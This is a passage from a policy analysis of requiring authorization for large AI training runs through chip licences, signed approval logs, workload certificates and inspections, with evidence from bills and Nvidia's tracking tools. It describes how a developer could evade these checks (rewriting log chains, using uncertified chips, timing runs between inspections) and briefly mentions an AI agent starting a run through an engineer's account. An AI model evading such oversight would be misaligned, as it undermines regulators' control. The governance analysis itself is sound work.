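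The case for requiring a signed authorization assumes that wrongly stopping a run is much less harmful than wrongly allowing one. That may be true for the largest runs, since a delayed developer mostly loses time and money. It is less convincing if a rival abroad is training a comparable model without an approval gate, because the delay could leave the less careful developer ahead.

### Leverage at every renewal

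An approval at the start gives a regulator one chance to refuse, while an operating licence, a renewable permission that the chip checks, gives the regulator another chance each time it expires. Foster favours licences that last about six months and chips that check the expiry date against their own trusted clock at startup. This is called offline licensing because the chip does not need a constant connection to the regulator.

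Foster values the renewal date mainly because it helps enforce other rules. He argued that governments will probably require the owners of large clusters to report what they are doing with them, and that some owners may ignore the requirement. His example was Elon Musk deciding that he no longer had to report because he was Elon Musk. The licensing body could then raise the matter when Musk's licence came up for renewal, which Foster called "a touch point for enforcement".

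The threat of refusing to renew a cluster's licence works only if the regulator is willing to carry it out. A large cluster may serve hospitals, banks and millions of other users while it trains models. Refusing renewal over a missing report would harm all of them, and the owner would know that the regulator was reluctant to do it. Licences for smaller groups of chips would make the threat more believable, since the regulator could shut down the chips used for training and leave the rest running.

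A six-month licence is long enough for six consecutive runs of the example's size before the owner has to renew it. It gives the regulator power over a company's future training but does not let the regulator stop a particular run. That would require a much shorter licence, or a chip that checks the job as well as the date.

Another proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), is a tamper-resistant unit that would check a chip's work against a set of rules. One rule could require a signature for any large training job. Regulators could update the rules, so they could lower the size threshold as training methods improved.

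Foster also wants licences because he hopes they would make international conferences on AI safety "mean something". He does not think other democracies would accept a system in which an American president alone decided who could keep running their chips, so he would divide the signing power among several countries, which would have to agree on the conditions for a licence. His plan depends on these governments setting strict conditions, but they might instead use licences to favour their own companies.

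### Checking where a chip is

None of the chip-security or emergency-shutdown bills that Congress was considering in early December 2026 would require approval before training starts. The Chip Security Act, the most advanced measure Foster supports, covers only the location of chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its central provisions. Within a year of the act becoming law, the commerce secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export to a foreign country or transfer within one. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. The requirement would not apply to a cluster in Texas whose chips never left the United States.

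The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be an inspection, a sworn statement from the company or an electronic location check. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, objects that the text asks for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, which might give an owner time to move things before the inspectors arrived.

Foster's talk describes how an electronic check could work. A trusted device at a known place in the data centre sends a chip an unpredictable message, which the chip signs with its built-in secret key and returns. Light travels about three kilometres in 10 microseconds, so if the signed reply arrives within that time, the chip can be no more than 1.5 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. At 10 microseconds each, the device could check 100,000 chips in about one second. The check does not show what the chips are computing,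 so every chip in an unapproved training run could pass.

Supporters of the act emphasize how little it would do. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs it, says the "sole function" of location verification would be to confirm a chip's approximate region. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the draft bill banned any feature that could disable a chip without due process. The draft also put off stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. Foster said operating licences were also left for the government to study. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out that the act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off.

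Industry groups have questioned even the location check. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." On 12 November, however, MIT Technology Review published Foster's account of his technical discussions with Nvidia. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, by his account, Nvidia's representatives told him that of course they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account.

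Nvidia's later conduct makes Foster's account more believable. On 30 November the company said cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks where each chip is and whether it is genuine. According to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026), the system covers more than 100,000 chips, which is enough for the example run. The announcement did not give the software any role in approving training runs.

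The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing soon was the annual defence authorization bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by October the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The act was one of three chip bills that senators were considering adding.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The same day, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an advocate who put the chance of at least a couple of them passing at up to 65%. Location tracking was still only a candidate for the final text, which Rehman expected later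 that month.

### Licensing a chip to operate

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. He has had this goal since at least May 2025, when Reuters reported that stopping unlicensed chips from starting up would be technically more complex than checking their location.

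The political setting will be more favourable to Foster because Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But President Trump could still veto a separate licensing bill, and Foster has described the bill only in outline.

An export licence, unlike an operating licence, is permission to ship a chip. The Commerce Department expanded its export rules on 19 November 2026, partly to keep Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre, in any country, that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. A company that breaks the rule may face penalties, but the chip will work without a licence.

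Foster's bill could put the check inside the chip, but from what he has described, it would license chips rather than individual training runs. The owner of 100,000 licensed chips could start the example run without asking anyone. A licence might require the owner to get approval for each large run, but an owner who ignored that condition would face a refusal only at the next renewal, possibly months after the run had finished.

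### Shutting a system down and approving a run

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would apply at a later stage than an authorization required before training. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Companies would have to report certain incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

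The bill uses two tests to decide which systems it covers, and both make it a poor fit for controlling training. The computing used for training must have cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, which the example run would reach at about $1.45 per chip-hour. A company offering the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and a model still in training has earned nothing. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that led to the bill.

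In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) argues that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who may use AI kill switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu, newly elected to House Democrats' fourth-ranking post, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrived in January. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, concerns transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but would not require anyone's approval before training.

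In September, Ro Khanna was reportedly drafting a plan for a federal agency to license the training of the most advanced models. This plan comes closest to requiring approval for a particular run, but as described it included no hardware check. Foster's plan would make the chips check for permission, but the permission would not depend on what the owner was training. A law that gated training would have to combine the two, with an approval for each large run and chips that would not start the run without it.

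## The case for approval records checked afterwards

Developers could start signing approvals for their training runs now, since signing takes a fraction of a second and needs no new hardware. Chips that refuse unapproved runs are still a proposal. Supporters of record-keeping would let each run start on the developer's schedule and have inspectors check the approvals afterwards.

Checking approval records afterwards does much less harm than a gate when reviewers are slow or wrong. In the earlier example of 50 large runs a year, waiting three days for each set of signatures wasted $720 million of chip time. Reviewers could avoid that waste by reading the same documents while the chips work. An inspector who misjudges a safe run would also ask the developer a question, rather than stop the run as a key holder would. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025)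 suggests that an inspector with ambiguous evidence could first ask for clarification, then investigate, and demand a temporary pause or impose a partial penalty only if doubts remain.

### How arms-control inspectors work

Most arms control relies on inspection too. Baker and colleagues adapted a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check nuclear programmes. In their version, organizations declare their large clusters and how they use them, a verifier periodically checks that the declarations are accurate and complete, and governments decide how to respond to violations. The IAEA likewise reports apparent violations, mainly to the UN Security Council, and leaves enforcement to states. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, but neither held a code that could lock the other's missiles.

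The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare relevant activities and open facility records to inspectors. It also allows short-notice inspections of any facility in any member state. The state has no right to refuse, but nobody has yet used this power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites the convention as a direct precedent for making AI developers keep records and disclose them on request. He thinks developers would accept this more readily than full-time auditors in their offices, but that it would give weaker evidence.

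A rival government may also find inspection easier to accept than a gate. Inspectors who read its records might learn some of its secrets, but a foreign key holder could stop its research. Inspectors may miss violations, though. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies.

### Making a record hard to forge

A plain list of approvals would not protect against a dishonest developer, who could add a missing entry before an inspection. A better record starts with a signed approval like the one for the example run, which specifies the program, the number of chips and the amount of computing. The approver would also sign a fingerprint of the data list, which contains a separate fingerprint for each file. If an engineer swapped a file, the list would change and the signature would no longer match it.

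*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype of this kind of record. Engineers submit training jobs to a platform, which fingerprints the inputs and the finished model and signs a record that outsiders can check. The prototype handles only small models that classify or make predictions from tables and images. The platform signs everything with a single key, so whoever controls that key could sign a convincing record of a run that never happened. For a large run, the approver would need a separate key that the platform could not use.

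The next step is to link the entries so that nobody can quietly remove one. Suppose the approval for the example run is entry 41. Entry 42 contains the fingerprint of entry 41, entry 43 contains the fingerprint of entry 42, and so on. If the developer deletes or edits entry 41, the fingerprint in entry 42 no longer matches the entry before it.

The developer could still alter an entry and rewrite every later one to fit. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calls ordinary server logs "self-certifying" because the organization that produces them also controls the system that could change them. Somebody outside the company therefore has to hold a recent fingerprint. An inspector who received the fingerprint of entry 60 last Friday will see that the rewritten chain does not match it. The fingerprint also proves that entry 41 existed by Friday. If the developer had to send one every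 day, it could backdate an approval by a day at most.

Linking log entries reveals when one has been deleted but not when one was never written, and the developer controls the software that writes them. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) gives the example of an operator that replaces an audited model with a different one. The operator's log can name a human approver and carry a valid signature on every entry, yet describe a model that never ran. Closing this gap requires hardware-generated evidence that the operator cannot rewrite.

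Baker and colleagues propose that chips sign workload certificates, which state that a particular model came from particular code and data. The certificates depend on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved system software. When loading a job, the developer declares whether the job is training and where the model and data will sit in memory. The system software checks the declaration against what the chips do and signs the result with a key that the developer cannot read. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip shipped in large numbers in 2023 and 2024, already has secure boot, keys fused in at manufacture and a way to prove its state remotely.

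Certificates are only as trustworthy as these protections, and researchers have broken similar ones. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student with a laptop who defeated a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. A developer might also disguise a model in memory as something else, and nobody has a complete method for recognizing it. Or the developer could run unrecorded work on added chips that sign nothing, so the certified chips would have to check that every other chip in the cluster was certified. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that hardware evidence of this kind does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

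The inspector also has to know that the developer has handed over every certificate. Each chip could keep a running count in storage that the developer cannot edit. Baker and colleagues also describe using operating licences for record-keeping. A few of the developer's own chips would license the rest, and the inspector would monitor every message to and from those few. The developer could license any run it wanted, but the inspector would know about it.

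### Matching the approval to the work

The inspector then compares the approvals with the certificates. A certificate for the example run should contain the same code and data fingerprints as entry 41, a start date after the approval, and a total of no more than 10^26 FLOP. If a certificate has no matching approval, the run was unapproved. If many chip-hours have no certificate, the developer may have hidden a run, so the inspector also needs the chip-hour accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe.

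An inspector who does not trust the certificates can re-run random pieces of the declared job. Suppose the developer divides the record of the example run into 1,000 equal pieces and falsifies 5% of them. If the inspector re-runs 60 random pieces, the chance of picking at least one false piece is about 95%. The re-runs would use about 4 million chip-hours, or 6% of the original run.

The calculation assumes that the inspector can recognize a false piece, which is difficult because two honest runs of the same program produce different models. Chips complete operations in varying orders, which causes small rounding differences that build up over millions of steps. Developers can force a run to repeat more exactly, but *OVIG* (2026) warns that this can make training more expensive or change how it works. Mathematical proofs that a run followed its declared process avoid the problem but are still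 too expensive for routine use on large models.

Inspectors could also measure a cluster from outside, with devices attached to existing chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested whether the electric current a chip draws matches the job its owner declares. The check worked when the monitor had reference recordings of every declared job. When a job was missing from the reference entirely, the monitor raised the alarm almost continuously. When the researchers used a job's recordings only to set the alarm threshold, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed real violations. The researchers recorded their own honest runs, but a real inspector would probably have to get the recordings from the developer.

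Data traffic would reveal more than electric current, but there is too much of it to store in full. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single tap on a cluster's network would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. An inspector could instead keep random samples. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes keeping fingerprints of all the data that enters and leaves the cluster.

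Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around most of these technical checks until researchers have done much more work on them. Checks that rely on people are easier to set up at short notice. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. An unapproved run of that size would have many potential witnesses, though that number would fall as AI takes over more of the work. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way, but he thinks this would fail against a highly competent adversary. He also points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects.

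Witnesses have to be able to report safely. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. The company said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they were pushing for more cooperation on safety across the industry. A system that relies on insiders would need a reporting channel that the company had agreed to in advance and could not punish people for using.

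### What developers and governments require now

Most existing practices only document or review training, but some of OpenAI's rules can stop a run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

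A safety case is a record, but its review can block training. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes rules that OpenAI was still introducing. Under these rules, another member of the team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

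The vetoes would work well as a two-person rule because each reviewer can refuse and should understand the work. But the account doesn't describe any check in the cluster that would stop an engineer from starting a run without a safety case. Ignored alerts trigger the automatic pause, so an unapproved run that raised no alerts would continue.

OpenAI has also stopped training by its own decision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and had put its largest planned run on hold. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before its release. Training belongs to the research stage, so these reviews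 come after much of it is done. The company wrote these rules itself and can change them.

Outside evaluators working in AI laboratories can document training but cannot prevent it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes some of the terms. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, training data and researchers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Anthropic has promised METR "employee-like access"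 to its systems, except in areas such as the design of its models, according to Hindustan Times.

OpenAI presented these agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), so a company that trained a model without its auditor's approval would break its commitment legally.

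State law has more force but applies later. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. The framework's risk assessments cover models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. They do not require anyone's approval before a training run starts.

### When the inspector comes too late

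Suppose a developer starts the 29-day example run without approval on a random day in a 90-day inspection cycle. The run finishes before the next inspection if it starts in the first 61 days, which has a probability of 61/90, or about 68%. The table shows the same calculation for other inspection intervals.

| Days between inspections | Chance that the run finishes first |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0% |
| 30 | 3% |
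| 90 | 68% |
| 365 | 92% |

A developer that knew the inspection dates would start the day after an inspection and always finish before the next one, with about two months to spare on a 90-day cycle. Unannounced inspections would remove that certainty. If they came at random times but still averaged one every 90 days, the run would finish before the next inspection about 72% of the time, whatever day the developer started.

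Suppose inspections follow a fixed schedule and a training run starts at a random time. If the run finishes before the next inspection, the developer has the completed model for about a month, on average, before anyone checks, which is plenty of time to copy it. Better training methods make the problem worse by shortening runs. At the slow end of the estimates Barnett cites, a run that produced an equally capable model a year later would take just under ten days and finish before a 90-day inspection about 89% of the time.

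Inspectors could instead stay on site. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An inspector who checked a cluster's job list every day would find the unapproved run about four weeks before it finished. The inspector would then have to check the run against the approvals, and someone with authority would have to order the developer to stop. If a court took six weeks to rule on the order, daily inspection would give no better chance of stopping the run than inspection every 90 days.

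### Whether penalties can do the work of a gate

Supporters of records can reply that inspectors don't have to catch the run in progress, because a developer that expects inspectors to find out eventually and the penalty to be large enough will not start. To deter a company that weighs gains against losses, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed the expected gain. If an unapproved model would bring in $2 billion, the penalty has to exceed about $2.1 billion when inspectors would discover the run 95% of the time, and about $6.7 billion when they would discover it only 30% of the time.

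Slow inspections matter much less on this argument, because an inspector with a reliable record of chip use could still find 69 million unexplained chip-hours at the end of the year. Scher informally estimates that if governments made frontier AI research illegal, total effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the government will enforce the law.

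Detection has to be likely by every route a developer might take, because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a developer who wants to hide a violation will choose the part of the system where inspectors are least likely to notice. Excellent records at declared data centres would therefore do little to deter a training run at a secret one. A developer could also refuse to cooperate with inspectors, so Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as evidence of a serious violation, as nuclear inspectors can.

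The developer also has to believe that the government will impose the penalty, which may be hard if its new model has become important to the economy or the military. A company close to bankruptcy has little to lose from a fine of any size. Personal liability could help with both problems. The American Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify each quarter's financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. A similar rule could require an executive to certify that every large training run had approval. The penalties available against a government that broke an agreement include sanctions and export controls, which also hurt the countries that impose them.

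If a single run could cause a catastrophe, a penalty that deters nearly everyone is not enough, because punishing the developer would not reverse the harm. The penalty also cannot directly deter an AI agent that starts a run through an engineer's account. It can only give the company a strong reason to prevent this, and a company that took the penalty seriously might put a gate on its own cluster.

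## The case against authorization controls in AI chips

A company can remove an approval gate it puts on its own cluster, but a control built into the chip would bind every later owner. Opponents object to this whether or not they think some training runs are dangerous. They claim that such a control would give attackers a new way in, give too much power to whoever operates it, and drive buyers to other suppliers, and that engineers cannot make it work. The evidence varies considerably between these claims.

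Nvidia made the best-known statement of the case in August 2025. The White House and members of both houses of Congress had proposed location checks for exported chips, and the Chinese government had summoned the company a week earlier to express concern about the idea. In a post in English and Chinese, Nvidia said that backdoors (hidden ways around normal security controls) and kill switches "would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would "fracture trust in US technology", according to the Taipei Times.

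### A new way in for attackers

Adding a mechanism that lets a chip refuse work gives attackers something to misuse. A programming mistake or a stolen key could then affect every chip that contains the mechanism.

Nvidia's post used the Clipper chip as its example. The National Security Agency designed this encryption chip for telephones, and the Clinton administration proposed it in 1993. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so police with legal authority could collect both halves and decode a call. To make this possible, the calling phone sent a block of data identifying its chip, and the receiving chip would not decode the call until it had checked the block.

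In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the check relied on a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. A caller could try random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour on average. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the police could not decode it.

Blaze's method let users escape the government's control but did not let a thief listen to anybody, so it is weak evidence for Nvidia's warning that a lock endangers honest owners. A scandal in Greece is stronger evidence. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's, by taking over software in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges that the manufacturer had written for police wiretaps.

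Supporters can reply that the danger depends on the design. A thief who steals the key to a remote shutdown command can shut down everyone's chips, while a thief who steals the key that signs operating licences can issue false permissions but cannot use it to turn chips off. Secure boot already depends on the manufacturer's signing key, so the theft of that key would be dangerous even without a licensing system. On location checks, CSIS reports that the draft Chip Security Act prohibited features that could weaken a chip's cybersecurity, though a legal prohibition would not stop engineers from making mistakes.

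An attacker can also stop chips by preventing the renewal of their operating licences. Suppose licences expire at evenly spread times, each chip renews on the day its licence runs out, and someone knocks the licensing office offline for three days. Fewer than 2% of chips would stop with six-month licences, compared with about 43% with seven-day licences. A regulator who wants to be able to end a 29-day training run needs the short licences, and so must either accept that an outage would stop more chips or let chips renew well before the expiry date.

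### Power over machines that other people own

Nvidia also compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides that the buyer should not be driving. The American law professors Aaron Perzanowski and Jason Schultz argue more broadly in *The End of Ownership* (2016) that when a product depends on software the seller controls, buyers can lose ordinary ownership rights, such as the right to repair it, resell it or use it as they like. Nuclear locks did not raise this problem, because the United States was locking its own weapons.

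In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth millions of dollars from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city. Some of it ended up in Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked it remotely. People who worry about smuggled AI chips would like to be able to disable them in the same way. The writer Cory Doctorow, a critic of such locks, pointed out that a manufacturer that can disable a looter's tractor can also disable a farmer's. So can anyone who breaks into the manufacturer's systems, or any government that can give the company orders.

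Foreign buyers worry most about government orders. Writers on technological sovereignty, the idea that a country should control the technology it depends on, often cite the International Criminal Court. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the court's chief prosecutor had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The court still decided later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source alternative from Germany.

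Cutting off the prosecutor's email did not require a lock in a chip, so the incident is a weaker argument against locks in particular. American companies can already cut off customers who rent their services. But a customer who buys chips outright can currently keep using them after a dispute with Washington, and an operating licence would end that protection. For a government planning to run its hospitals or army on American chips, this is probably the most serious objection.

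Supporters reply that the law already restricts what owners may do with dangerous property. A pilot, for example, needs a licence to fly an aircraft he owns. Foster's plan to divide the signing power among several countries is meant to address the sovereignty objection, though it would not satisfy a country left out of the group. But a government that wants to take away a company's aircraft usually has to justify itself to a court if the company contests it, whereas with an operating licence the chips could stop first and the owner would have to argue afterwards. Supporters of a gate see this as an advantage for the largest training runs, but it is harder to defend when a bank also relies on the same chips.

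### Buyers who go elsewhere

China's summons of Nvidia shows that merely proposing such controls can alarm customers, since Nvidia said its chips contained no backdoors. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It is hard to say how much of this came from fear of hidden controls, because China also wants to build up its own chipmakers.

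Huang's main commercial argument is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives its rival Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. An opinion article in The Business Times, *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, calls this the strongest argument against tighter rules. Huang was talking about export limits, but locks would have a similar effect if Chinese buyers refused locked chips.

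Critics of chip controls often compare them with the satellite rules that Congress passed in 1998. Two years earlier, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite had crashed, and engineers from the satellite's manufacturer, Loral, had helped review the failure. Congress feared that such help would improve Chinese missiles, so it moved commercial communications satellites onto the list of controlled weapons, where export licensing by the State Department was slower and stricter. American manufacturers then lost market share, and a European competitor advertised satellites free of controlled American parts, some of which China launched. Congress let the president loosen the rules in a law signed in January 2013.

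The satellite case is good evidence that foreign buyers will pay to avoid American restrictions when another supplier offers a comparable product. It is less clear how much of the lost market share the rules caused, because demand for satellites also collapsed when the telecommunications boom ended around 2000. The rules also put no controls inside the satellites. A buyer who obtained a licence got a satellite that the State Department couldn't switch off, so the case is not evidence of how much more strongly buyers would object to a built-in lock.

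Supporters reply that only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so buyers have fewer alternatives than satellite customers did. Smuggling is evidence for this, since people would not take legal risks to obtain Nvidia's chips if Huawei's were good enough. Still, a smuggler's customers want chips that work without anyone's permission, so their demand is weak evidence of what a legitimate buyer in, say, Brazil or Indonesia would accept. The effect would also build up slowly, because a country could buy locked American chips for several years while it paid for a domestic replacement.

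### Whether engineers can make it work

The Semiconductor Industry Association questioned whether it was feasible to track chips with location checks, which are much simpler than locks. Technology trade associations have also asked that the method be "validated at a global deployment scale" before a law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can test a system at that scale before deploying it. It adds that working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 and that Nvidia has described location checks in software as "technically feasible to develop".

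The independent experts Reuters interviewed in 2025 agreed with Foster that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia matches the company's own description, but it does not explain why Nvidia had not acted voluntarily. According to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review that he never asked the company that question.

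The industry has a stronger point about precision. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Foster's example of a trusted device inside the data centre would be far more accurate, but somebody would have to install and protect it. An error of 20 miles could hide a move from Singapore to the Malaysian state of Johor, which lies just across a narrow strait and has many data centres, though it would not hide a move to Shenzhen.

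Infobae reports that CSET also concluded in September 2026 that having chips signal their location was the cheapest option in the Chip Security Act. MIT Technology Review judged the signals harder to evade than inspections or sworn statements.

It is still unclear whether an authorization lock on AI chips would work. A location check can tolerate mistakes because an inspector can visit a site with a strange result, but an error in a lock either stops a legitimate customer or lets a forbidden training run proceed. The lock also has to withstand tampering by an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time, as the designers of nuclear locks had to assume a thief would have.

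A lock on AI chips could be both ineffective and dangerously powerful. A determined government might defeat the lock on its own chips, while a hospital or university that never tries to would remain exposed to attackers and to the licensing office. The Clipper chip had the same defect, since criminals who knew Blaze's method could have evaded police wiretaps while the government kept ordinary users' keys. Supporters need a lock that even a well-funded developer could not break on 100,000 chips without someone noticing.

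### What Nvidia has done

Nvidia's position on tracking has changed a lot since 2025. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reported that in May 2025 Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" that people were smuggling the company's AI chips to China. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and that Nvidia said could not disable them. In October 2026 the company still dismissed the known diversion of controlled American products as tiny compared with the computing capacity China already had.

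Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out computing for AI) outside the United States would have to use the software. The stated purpose was to combat "possible smuggling and diversion", according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

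TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the software as a program that the operator installs on its servers to read operating data from the chips and send it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Anyone can inspect the source code, and the program can read data but not change the chips' settings. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, the software also uses attestation, a signed statement from the chip that proves it is genuine and correctly configured. The software works with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without attestation. The system also uses communication delays to judge location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

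The operator can show the results to Commerce Department auditors who want to know which chips it has and where they are. Fleet Intelligence reports on chips but does not authorize their use. If an operator removed the software, Nvidia would stop receiving data and might become suspicious, but the chips would keep working. Nvidia could refuse to sell that operator more chips. Nvidia has not announced a start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has not disclosed any penalties.

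A location report also does not detect people who use chips remotely from abroad. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, saying at the 3 December hearing that Chinese developers were reportedly using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips would be where Nvidia expected them to be. Nvidia has promised to apply the new federal rules on remote access worldwide, but enforcing them depends on knowing who the customers are.

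Opponents of chip controls could take the episode as a warning. Under political pressure from Washington, a tool that Nvidia introduced as optional became compulsory for a group of foreign customers in less than a year, even though Congress had not yet passed the Chip Security Act. Supporters can answer that the company adopted a tracking requirement without any sign of the disaster it had predicted. That answer applies only to tracking, because Nvidia's August 2025 warning was mainly about backdoors and kill switches, and Fleet Intelligence cannot stop a chip.

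Most senators at the hearing were interested only in Huang. He had resigned on 12 November over his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for smuggling, and Nvidia had recently reinstated him. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he testified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026). He said he did not believe Megaspeed was responsible. His admission undercuts Nvidia's earlier claim that there was no problem for tracking to solve, but it does not show whether a lock would be safe.

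John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said after a closed session two days earlier that Huang had softened his opposition to laws against chip diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party*. In his opening statement to the Senate, Huang listed Fleet Intelligence among Nvidia's measures against smuggling, which he said no company could stop alone. He also said that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully, whatever the policy is, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*. He was speaking about export controls, but taken literally, the promise would also cover a law requiring operating licences in Nvidia's chips.

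## Whether a training run is similar enough to a nuclear weapon

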